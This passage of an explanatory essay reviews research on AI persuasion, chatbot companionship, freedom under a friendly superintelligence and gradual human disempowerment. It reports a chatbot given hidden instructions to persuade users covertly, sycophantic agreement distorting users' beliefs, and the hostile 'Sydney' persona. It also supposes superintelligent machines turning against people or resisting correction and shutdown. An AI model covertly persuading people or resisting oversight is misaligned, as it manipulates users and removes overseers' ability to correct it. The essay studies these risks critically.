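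Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would have switched sides in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the quiet persuasion, with a margin of error that includes zero for the latter.

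The quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention. This lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain why it persuaded people so little. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a real argument. People in this group also rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it.

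Timing explains part of the gap between 21 points and 1. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had seen the quiet chatbot's remarks days or weeks before the measurement. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg's experiments, only about 3 points would remain within a year.

A one-point shift is small for one person, but a company with a billion users would be pushing all of them at once, and an even smaller shift can decide a referendum. The company would risk exposure, since outsiders could ask its chatbot the same questions every week and notice when the answers began to favor one side. However, Velez and colleagues used only hidden instructions rather than training a model to be persuasive, and they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views.

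### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Machines could very easily satisfy some human impulses, such as the desire to form attachments. A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't become bored or irritable. People who talk to one may feel less lonely, or they may stop calling their friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak with a neutral voice or speak with a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or any subject they liked.

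By the end of the trial, people were on average very slightly less lonely, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused either change. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups support firmer conclusions, though the differences were small. For the same amount of use, people who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those assigned to discuss personal matters were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own subjects.

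People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not randomly assign how long each person talked to it. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. People used it for only about five minutes a day on average, much less than someone with an AI companion might.

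Later studies have found mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of a companion predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. In one trial, daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than daily messages with a chatbot did, though the human pairs had met briefly first. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness chatbot felt better than students without one. Sharma and colleagues mention two other randomised trials from 2025 that found no clear long-term benefit.

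*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes that the effects depend on who uses these systems and how. People who already have few friends are more likely to use a chatbot for company. A housebound widower and a student who skips parties to talk to a chatbot could easily get opposite results, so the average effect would not describe either of them well.

### Much stronger machines

Present systems can change people's opinions for a while, and some people come to rely on them for judgments they used to make themselves. None of the experiments tested whether a machine can remove a deep desire, such as the wish for children, and an ethics committee would probably not approve one that did. People also give up a view on basic income much more easily than a love of climbing.

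There are some reasons to think that intelligence alone would not make a machine irresistible. In Hackenburg's experiments, coached world-class debaters were only about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and the AI was only about 1.4 times as persuasive as the debaters. Tripling the number of claims the AI made, from 12 to 37, increased its persuasive effect by about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another tripling would raise the effect from about 14 points to 18, but the user would have to read over a hundred claims. A more intelligent machine can't make people read faster or care about a subject that bores them.

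But a stronger machine could change what people want without arguing better in a chat window. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists other advantages that an AI has over a human persuader. It can draft many replies and send only the most persuasive, it never tires, and it can learn from every other person it has talked to. An assistant that also chose someone's news, planned her weekends and introduced her to new people would have far more openings to influence her than the 3.4% of conversations in the stealth experiment. Without ever mentioning climbing, it could book her into a pottery class on the best days for the mountains, seat her next to someone charming, and let her wants change over several years.

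An eight-week experiment could not detect this. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied are also weak evidence about a machine that set out to change people, because the distortions in them seem to have come mostly from a habit of agreeing. It is reasonable to conclude that mass persuasion is harder than many people feared, at least for a chatbot that has to hide what it is doing, but it would be rash to assume that it will stay that hard.

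### When is a changed desire still one's own?

A desire can be a person's own even if someone else instilled it. Hardly anyone chooses their first language, their favourite childhood food or the football team they support.

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the change would catch some of the harm, as it did with the users who regretted their messages. But the man on the noisy street would say he was happy, and so would the people whose brains the humanoids operated on. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most people who had come to believe something false showed no regret, because they still believed it.

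Asking people beforehand would protect the man on the street, who wanted quiet. But it would also rule out much of growing up, because a ten-year-old who finds kissing disgusting would refuse to become a teenager who doesn't.

The two answers can also conflict in the same way whether the influence is good or bad. Suppose Bob's machine offers him piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson and comes to love the rest. The ratings could be the same as before, −100 and then +100 every time, yet most people would be pleased for him. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone whether an influence was good.

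A desire is more plausibly someone's own if they would keep it after hearing an honest account of where it came from, and if they remain free to try something else. Bob's piano lessons let him experience playing the piano and judge for himself whether he likes it. The boy can find out exactly how his grandmother got him to like olives, by giving him a small piece every Sunday, and go on liking them. But the gambler on the bus might feel differently about his game if he learned that its designers had staged the near-misses to keep him playing. And the man on the noisy street might want his old wish back if he learned that the machine had talked him out of it to save money on windows.

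By this standard, people can let a machine influence them and even decide things for them. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not count deference in itself as disempowerment. They look at whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not reflect their values. They think people have to discover those values for themselves, so an AI that replaces a user's judgment with its own could disempower the user even if it aims to help.

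A machine powerful enough to change what people want might also change how they react when they learn what it did. The man might hear about the windows and not mind. Someone else would then have to notice the change in him, perhaps a neighbour who remembered his complaints about the lorries. But if the neighbours had the same machine, they might have come to like the traffic too.

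## Would people be free under a friendly superintelligence?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine what might happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He meant it as a warning. As Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported, Minsky was thinking of computers that ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences and came to rate their own efficiency above their ethical obligations. (He also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which was far too early.)

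Forty-five years later, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak found the same prospect comforting. He said it would "turn out really good for humans", because machines clever enough to take charge would know that they had to look after nature, which includes humans (Snyder, 2015, *Apple's co-founder*). According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he had started feeding his dog filet steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated.

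Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree under even the friendliest superintelligence, because they would depend on its goodwill and could do nothing if it changed. Wozniak's dog is in a similar position. It eats better than many people do, but it gets steak only as long as Wozniak wants to buy it. Whether Sparrow is right depends partly on what freedom is.

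### Two ideas of freedom

Many people think they are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, a view the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Republican philosophers, who are named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, think people are not free if anyone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if nobody uses that power. They call being subject to such power "domination".

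The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the difference with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. One slave studies the master's moods, learns to please him, and suffers less and less interference. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave is becoming freer, although the master still owns him and he has to work to stay in favor.

Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. All of them have to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use, or a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. For the same reason, a machine could not justify closing the mountains by persuading climbers to stop climbing. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees, but adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because if someone can shut a door whenever he likes, people walk through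 it only because he lets them.

Someone can lack either kind of freedom while having the other:

| Situation | Is there much interference? | Can anyone interfere at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves with an easygoing master | No | Yes |
| A colony that its empire mostly ignores | No | Yes |
| The same colony after independence, with a busy government | Yes | No, if citizens control the government |
| A community where settled rules govern every detail of life | Yes, constantly | No |
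| People under a friendly superintelligence | Perhaps very little | Yes, according to Sparrow |

Few people would want to live in the community with all the rules, so domination can't be the only thing that matters.

Pettit's definition of domination, from 1997, has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in some of the choices that the other could otherwise make.

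In republican theory, interference is arbitrary if the people it affects do not control it, even if it is wise and predictable. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it that night and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Republicans think a state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if the citizens control it in a similar way.

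Pettit also has a rough test for freedom, which he calls the eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference that comes from someone's power to interfere. The test is about reasons rather than behaviour, so a man who is too shy to look at a shopkeeper is not under her power, and a worker who stares defiantly at a boss who can sack him at will is still under the boss's power.

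### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies these ideas to a superintelligence that wishes people well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that power goes unused.
2. A friendly superintelligence would be able to override people's choices, because it would be far more capable than they are.
3. For the same reason, people could not restrain it or remove it.
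4. Only its own wishes would then stop it from interfering, so it could interfere at will.
5. It would therefore dominate people, and they would be unfree however well it treated them.

Superintelligence would also fail the eyeball test. Sparrow remarks that looking into a machine's security cameras would not reassure anyone that it saw them as an equal. People would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it harder to plan if they had to wonder how it would react.

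Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only when doing so was in people's interests. A climber who thought the machine had misjudged her interests could tell it so, but she could not make it stop.

The machine might ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as civil servants are supposed to do. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion. But a government that respects its citizens' freedom has to do more than listen to them. If it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it, whereas the machine would consult people only for as long as it chose to.

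Finally, engineers might build a machine that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that people would still depend on its wishes, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine could never form such a desire. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Like Goertzel's Nanny, such a machine would also keep any mistakes its makers had put into its goals.

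Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all. He accepts that people might sometimes have good reason to become a machine's pets, but he wants them to see this as a threat rather than a promise.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which comes from the literature on superintelligence. Many writers in that literature assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If people could reliably confine the machine, it would not dominate them, although whoever controlled its confinement might.

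### Does a machine that cannot want to interfere have the power to?

Sparrow's doubt about agency is easy to answer. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) points out that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and that this doesn't make us any less agents.

It is harder to say whether such an incapacity removes the power. Suppose two men live alone on an island, and one is gentle by nature and three times as strong as the other. The stronger man is strong enough to take all the food, but he could never bring himself to do it. Some critics of republicanism would say that the weaker man is free. In their view, "domination" is only an obscure name for a lack of security against interference, and the weaker man is as secure as anyone could be. Republicans reply that making a master kinder is not the same as reducing his power.

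Pettit gives some support to both sides. He treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how agreeable the stronger party finds it to interfere. By that measure, a machine that found interference almost unthinkable would dominate people much less than a moody one. But he also holds that a husband with legal power over his wife dominates her even if he wishes he didn't have that power. These views are consistent if reluctance can reduce domination but not end it.

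Whether people would be free may depend on who maintains the machine's reluctance to use its power over them. If people could inspect its motives and correct them when they drifted, they would have some control over that power. If they could rely only on its good character, they would be in the position of the weaker islander, who depends on the stronger one's character. Unlike him, they would also face the risk that engineers had designed that character wrongly.

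A machine that could never want to harm anyone might still want to interfere. It could take away the climber's rope out of concern for her. To leave her free, it would have to be incapable of wanting to interfere without permission, as Bob would be if he could not imagine disobeying Andrea. Such a machine would be less of a master than one that merely loved people, but it would also let them do terrible things with its help.

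### Luck's reply

That last possibility is central to Luck's defence of a friendly superintelligence. He first explains why the best case matters so much. People board planes although a few crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board without asking about the odds. Likewise, if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we can refuse to build one without considering the odds.

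Luck then replaces the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, since it would know which action was best and nothing irrational would stop it from doing it. But it could still interfere with people's choices whenever it liked, and they could not remove it or deal with it as equals. Sparrow's answers to the objections apply here too, since God's goodness would make it a benevolent dictator, and it would consult people only if it chose to.

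So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument seems to have a reason to wish that God did not exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to. To avoid this conclusion, they need to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free.

To show why, Luck compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and they gradually become decadent and fearful. They decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that has superintelligence or might soon develop it. In one future, the machine cannot act against people's interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against their interests when that is right, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future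 is clearly better, although the machine in it dominates people.

He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, not maximally free. An ideal machine would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. It would not use this power against every wrong. For example, it should step in if a parent is about to burn a child with a cigarette, but not whenever a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, because parents' freedom to raise their children matters more than preventing such a minor wrong.

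Luck draws a partial parallel with parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents have to be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power completely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck uses the parallel only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

The comparison with God is weak in several ways. Someone who cares enough about freedom could agree that a world without God would be better in this respect. Swinburne's God is also good by definition, whereas a machine would be good only if its makers succeeded. And nobody has to decide whether to create God. A person could be glad to learn that a perfectly good ruler existed and still object to a company trying to build one, since the attempt might produce something else. Luck largely accepts this, and concludes that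 he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

His two futures are more convincing because they show that it can be worth losing some freedom to prevent an atrocity. But the machine is protecting the aliens from people, and the parent with the cigarette is also hurting someone else, so neither case gives the machine a reason to keep a climber off a mountain for her own good.

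The parallel with parents also supports limits on the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights made family life better by reducing parents' arbitrary power, even though nobody could remove that power completely. Similarly, even if Luck is right that life with a friendly superintelligence would be good overall, people would still have reason to take away any power over them that the machine did not need.

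### Does it matter that the master is a machine?

In Pettit's account, only control by another agent makes a choice unfree, and agents include companies and other organisations. A snowstorm can trap a climber in a hut for a week, but it does not dominate her because it is not an agent. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would not dominate anyone if it had no will of its own.

Even if a friendly superintelligence did not dominate people, its makers might. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's built-in values coerce its users, the main coercers are the people who decided how to align it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to current AI systems the republican idea that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them. A company that can change how its assistant treats a billion people has power over them even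 in years when it changes nothing. A friendly machine that obeyed its makers could therefore give them much more power over everyone else than human masters had before.

If the machine instead has a will of its own, some reasons for hating domination would be weaker. A wife who needs her husband's permission to travel suffers partly because the law ranks her below someone who is no better than she is. A machine that ruled everybody would not rank her below her husband, and it could stop him from bullying her. Luck quotes a 1997 passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could run a state that dominated nobody, but admits this may have been only a figure of speech.

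Some of the reasons for calling a human master's slaves unfree would apply at least as strongly to people under a friendly superintelligence. They would still have to please the machine, and they would have no remedy when it was wrong. A human master has to sleep, needs other people's help and eventually dies, so his slaves have some chance of escaping or outliving him. People under a machine might have no chance of doing either.

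### Rival machines

People might be safer with several machines that could restrain one another. Suppose there are three, each with a 10% chance of eventually turning against people, and any two can hold back the third. If the chances are independent, at least two will turn

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

If the machines always turn against people together, the danger is 10%, and the extra machines don't help. For a rough estimate of the danger when the machines are only partly linked, we can use Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. If there were a 77% chance that the three machines all turned or all stayed loyal, and a 23% chance that they acted independently, the danger would be about 8%. Loyalty to people may not follow the same pattern as forecasting errors, but machines trained in similar ways could well share flaws in both.

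Even if the danger were small, people would not be free in the republican sense, because they would still depend on two of the machines wanting to protect them. They would be freer if they could leave a machine that treated them badly and live under another, much as a worker with several job offers has less to fear from any one boss. But being able to leave gives people some power only if the machines want something from them. A boss loses a worker's labour when she leaves, while a superintelligence might lose very little when a person does.

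In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) finds that a single superintelligence would still dominate people even if it governed only one limited area under a constitution, with regular votes on whether to keep it. He is more hopeful about rival machines that check one another, and thinks any workable proposal would probably need several of them.

### A right of appeal with force behind it

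Republican theorists think citizens need somewhere to challenge the decisions of those who govern them, but being able to challenge a decision doesn't guarantee that it will change. National parliaments in the European Union can object to a draft law, and if enough of them do, the European Commission has to review it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about workers' right to take collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. As Rost explains, the Commission could have kept the proposal, and it said it was withdrawing it because it lacked support among national governments.

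An appeal against a superintelligence would need strong backing, such as a court that could order people to switch the machine off. But Minsky told Darrach in 1970 that switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply". The machine could safely ignore a court that would have to starve a city to enforce its ruling. People would need to be able to run their own farms, hospitals and power stations without the machine, and perhaps hold yearly drills in doing so.

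The machine would also have to let them reach the switch. Rost thinks this requires a machine that wants to accept correction, a design it cannot get around however clever it is, or a machine too weak to resist. With the first, people would again depend on the machine's wishes. Nobody has shown that the second is possible for a superintelligence, and a machine too weak to resist would hardly count as superintelligent. Rost also allows that a superintelligence might conclude that it should accept correction, because it could govern better if people trusted it.

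People with power have accepted limits on it when they could have tried to keep it. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months to deal with a military crisis. He dealt with it in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among other Romans, who could judge what he had done and make trouble for him if he stayed in office. Independent central banks face a similar check today, because legislators can see whether prices are rising too fast and can change a bank's instructions if it fails.

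Rost argues that these checks fail together once people can no longer judge the ruler's work for themselves. A court that cannot tell a good decision from a bad one doesn't know when to use the switch, even if the switch works. He therefore suggests limiting such a machine to areas where people can judge it by results, such as keeping trains running or preventing famine. People would find it much harder to tell whether it had been right to stop a research project because of a danger only it could understand.

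## Could people lose control of society without a machine takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a machine seizing power or anyone deciding to give it power. Companies, governments and households could each hand machines a little more of their work because the machines did it better or more cheaply. No machine would need to be superintelligent or disobey anyone. After enough of these sensible decisions, people might no longer be able to command resources or influence what happened to them.

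The argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
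4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people lose the power to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they could not even keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most. A baker who dislikes her customers still makes them good bread because she needs their money, and a king who despises his peasants still leaves them enough grain for the winter because he needs next year's harvest. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

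Being needed by a society has often protected people poorly. American slaveholders needed their slaves' work, so they refused to free them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies that depended on people have also murdered them in huge numbers. But they argue that such societies still left people some influence, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If societies no longer depended on people, even those limits on mistreatment might disappear.

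### The economy

Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers grow, ship and brew it, mostly for their own benefit. They do it for her because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output pays for labour. If machines did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make things for them.

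Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved on to other things. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make those decisions as well. Wages might rise for years before that happened. In a simplified model they present, wages grow while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

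Employers would have plenty of reasons to replace workers with AI. AI is cheap to copy and is not subject to payroll taxes, a minimum wage or workplace safety rules. The expectation of automation could also speed it up. Few eighteen-year-olds will spend seven years training for a profession they expect to disappear, and the resulting shortage of professionals would give employers another reason to use machines.

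Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' income goes from

60% × 100 = 60 to 10% × 1,000 = 100.

If workers' income rises from 60 to 100 while everyone else's rises from 40 to 900, workers are two-thirds richer. But their share of total income has fallen from 60% to 10%, so by that measure they have lost five sixths of their economic influence.

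Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be better off than before but have less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second when people need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose there are 20 plots to rent, and everyone spends a fifth of their income on rent. At first, total spending on rent is 20, so each plot costs 1, and workers spend 12 to rent 12 plots. By the end, total spending is 200 and each plot costs 10, so workers spend 20 but rent only 2 plots. They can afford more clothes and films than before, but they have a sixth as much land.

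If every household owned an equal part of the machines, labour's share of income could fall without reducing people's share, because they would also receive the income from the machines. But shareholders cannot go on strike, and those who let AI choose their investments may own a fortune without directing how it is used. Kulveit and colleagues also mention England's landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

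### Culture

Culture here means beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to living things that spread from host to host. A good bread recipe spreads because the people who use it eat well. Harmful ideas spread too, but the harm they do to their hosts limits how far. For example, a sect that forbids its members to eat will soon die out.

The harm an idea can do is limited while it needs people to spread it. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, an idea could do people a great deal of harm and keep spreading. AI could also make ideas spread faster. People took decades to become wary of spam and online propaganda, and they might not have that long to get used to something much more persuasive.

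An idea has spread through machines in one small case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as "Sydney", a moody and occasionally hostile character. People posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. But this is weak evidence that machines could take over culture, because Sydney spread largely through people's fascination with the character, and AI companies now usually adjust their models to keep it from appearing.

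Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position, with wonderful novels and songs that hardly affect how society develops.

### The state

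Rulers have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. For example, a state that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants willing soldiers may have to give them the vote.

The best evidence that people could lose control of society without a machine takeover comes from rentier states, which are countries that live mainly on oil or similar income. Their governments can pay off powerful groups without taxing ordinary people, and they tend to listen to ordinary people less. But Norway found oil in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had strong elections and courts, and it kept taxing its citizens. So a government that gets rich from AI need not stop listening to its citizens, particularly if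 its institutions are strong before the money arrives.

People inside the state can also refuse orders. In October 1989, East German police and soldiers stood ready to stop a march of about 70,000 people in Leipzig, but they let it pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A government with obedient drones would have much less to fear from a march. AI could also help it find likely organisers before they started planning one.

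Here is how the two kinds of disempowerment might look in each system:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but control a shrinking share of spending | People cannot afford the land, energy or food they need |
| Culture | Human art flourishes as a small part of a mostly machine-made culture | People cannot follow the culture around them, and it may exploit them |
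| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to decide what to do and write the laws | The state does not need people's cooperation and can put down any protest |

Many people would be happy with the life described in the middle column. Kulveit and colleagues still count that future as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources for goals it had chosen.

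### How each weakens the others

If companies stop serving people, voters can ask the state to step in, and if the state becomes oppressive, a free press can turn opinion against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks would hold, because companies, the state and public opinion can also influence one another in ways that harm people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. In the example above, suppose everyone spends 1% of their income on politics. At first workers outspend everyone else 3 to 2, but by the end the others outspend them 9 to 1.

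Using one system to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. People could eat, which matters, but they would depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Someone who criticised a minister might worry about losing next month's payment.

The pressure to use AI would also be similar everywhere. A newspaper, a ministry and a shoe factory all want to cut costs and keep up with their rivals. If they all came to depend on AI at about the same time, none of them could easily rescue the others.

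### Handing over decisions one at a time

People could also lose control of their own lives even while AI served them faithfully. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) assumes that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, until deciding anything important for themselves makes no sense. In this scenario, institutions then come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones.

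Driverless cars show how people could begin to lose control. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, so letting the car drive is an easy choice. An insurer might later refuse to cover human drivers. Someone could then miss her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the car's software rates the roads as too dangerous.

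Krook compares humanity's possible future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers unable to do so. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money and daily schedule even while she toured the world.

She hated it, so her case is a poor guide to a change that people might welcome at every step. But it suggests that such an arrangement can be hard to leave, because it is difficult to prove you can manage your own money while somebody else is managing it. Krook adds that people lose skills they don't use, so the argument for keeping the guardian would grow stronger every year. He cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, though this does not establish which caused which.

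Krook also assumes that nothing can make up for a loss of autonomy. That goes too far, since most people are happy to let a satnav choose the route. His worry depends only on the weaker claim that some decisions, such as whom to marry or what to believe, are worth making for oneself, even if one chooses badly.

### A model in which people can only lose

Governments could also lose the habit of making decisions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) starts from the familiar problem that governments respond to visible crises and neglect dangers that aren't visible yet. For example, a minister gets more credit for visiting a flood than for repairing a dyke.

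Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make this worse by pushing the most dramatic events to the top of everyone's screen. Governments would let AI handle more decisions to react faster. Experts in prevention would move to emergency work or leave, until nobody could question the AI's advice. The AI would keep following the values its makers gave it in, say, 2026, even after people's values had changed.

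Sahoo puts part of this into an equation. Let C be people's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and D the share of decisions they have delegated to it, from 0 to 1. Each year,

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if people leave the capacity unused).

In Sahoo's simulations, people who delegate everything and never use their own judgement lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, so less than half is left after four years and about 6% after fifteen. People pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Changing the rate of loss changes this to between 8 and 50 years, but people pass the point in every case.

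That agreement, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the result is robust, follows largely from the equation, in which capacity can never rise. If people noticed the problem and rebuilt a tenth of their missing capacity every year, capacity would level off at about 37% even with full delegation, instead of heading for zero. The figure of a tenth is invented, but the assumption that nobody ever rebuilds any capacity is at least as doubtful. Sahoo acknowledges that a smooth model like this cannot represent revolutions or other sudden changes.

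The historical evidence is also shaky. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 but still made up 52% of all federal spending. The two 2024 figures cannot both be right, because the whole budget was several trillion dollars.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. In these accounts, people slide towards catastrophe without much resistance, which Jedlička thinks is unlikely given history.

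English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička can imagine political movements forming around AI, with people who depend on it for their living on one side and people who have lost work or freedom because of it on the other.

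People also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they will take their money out and it will fail. Similarly, if a company lays off staff because of a bad business decision but the public blames AI, the backlash will be against AI. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often want it more, so Krook's party guest might become a keen supporter of the right to drive.

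Countries would react differently too. Jedlička thinks the European Union's job protection and social security might soften the shock, while China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent, which would require very different societies to reach the same outcome.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity". Many writers use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI's progress transforms everything. A social singularity would be a sudden change in society, caused by people expecting that point and strong enough to redirect AI's development. It could happen before superintelligent machines arrived and might prevent them from arriving, so predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

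This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to think people are safe. The machine-breakers fought hard, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that crushing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

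That delay could decide whether people keep control. A general strike seriously threatens an economy that runs on human work, but it is much less of a threat if labour's share has fallen to 10%. The accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how much people will resist, but Jedlička says less about whether late resistance would still work. People would need to become alarmed while the economy and the army still depended on them.

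### Resistance in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of the theory. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Voters decided 40 against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States.

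AI's effect on the Democrats' wide national victory is less clear. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The poll is compatible with Hashim's view, because someone who always votes Democrat can call AI a major factor even if it did not change her vote.

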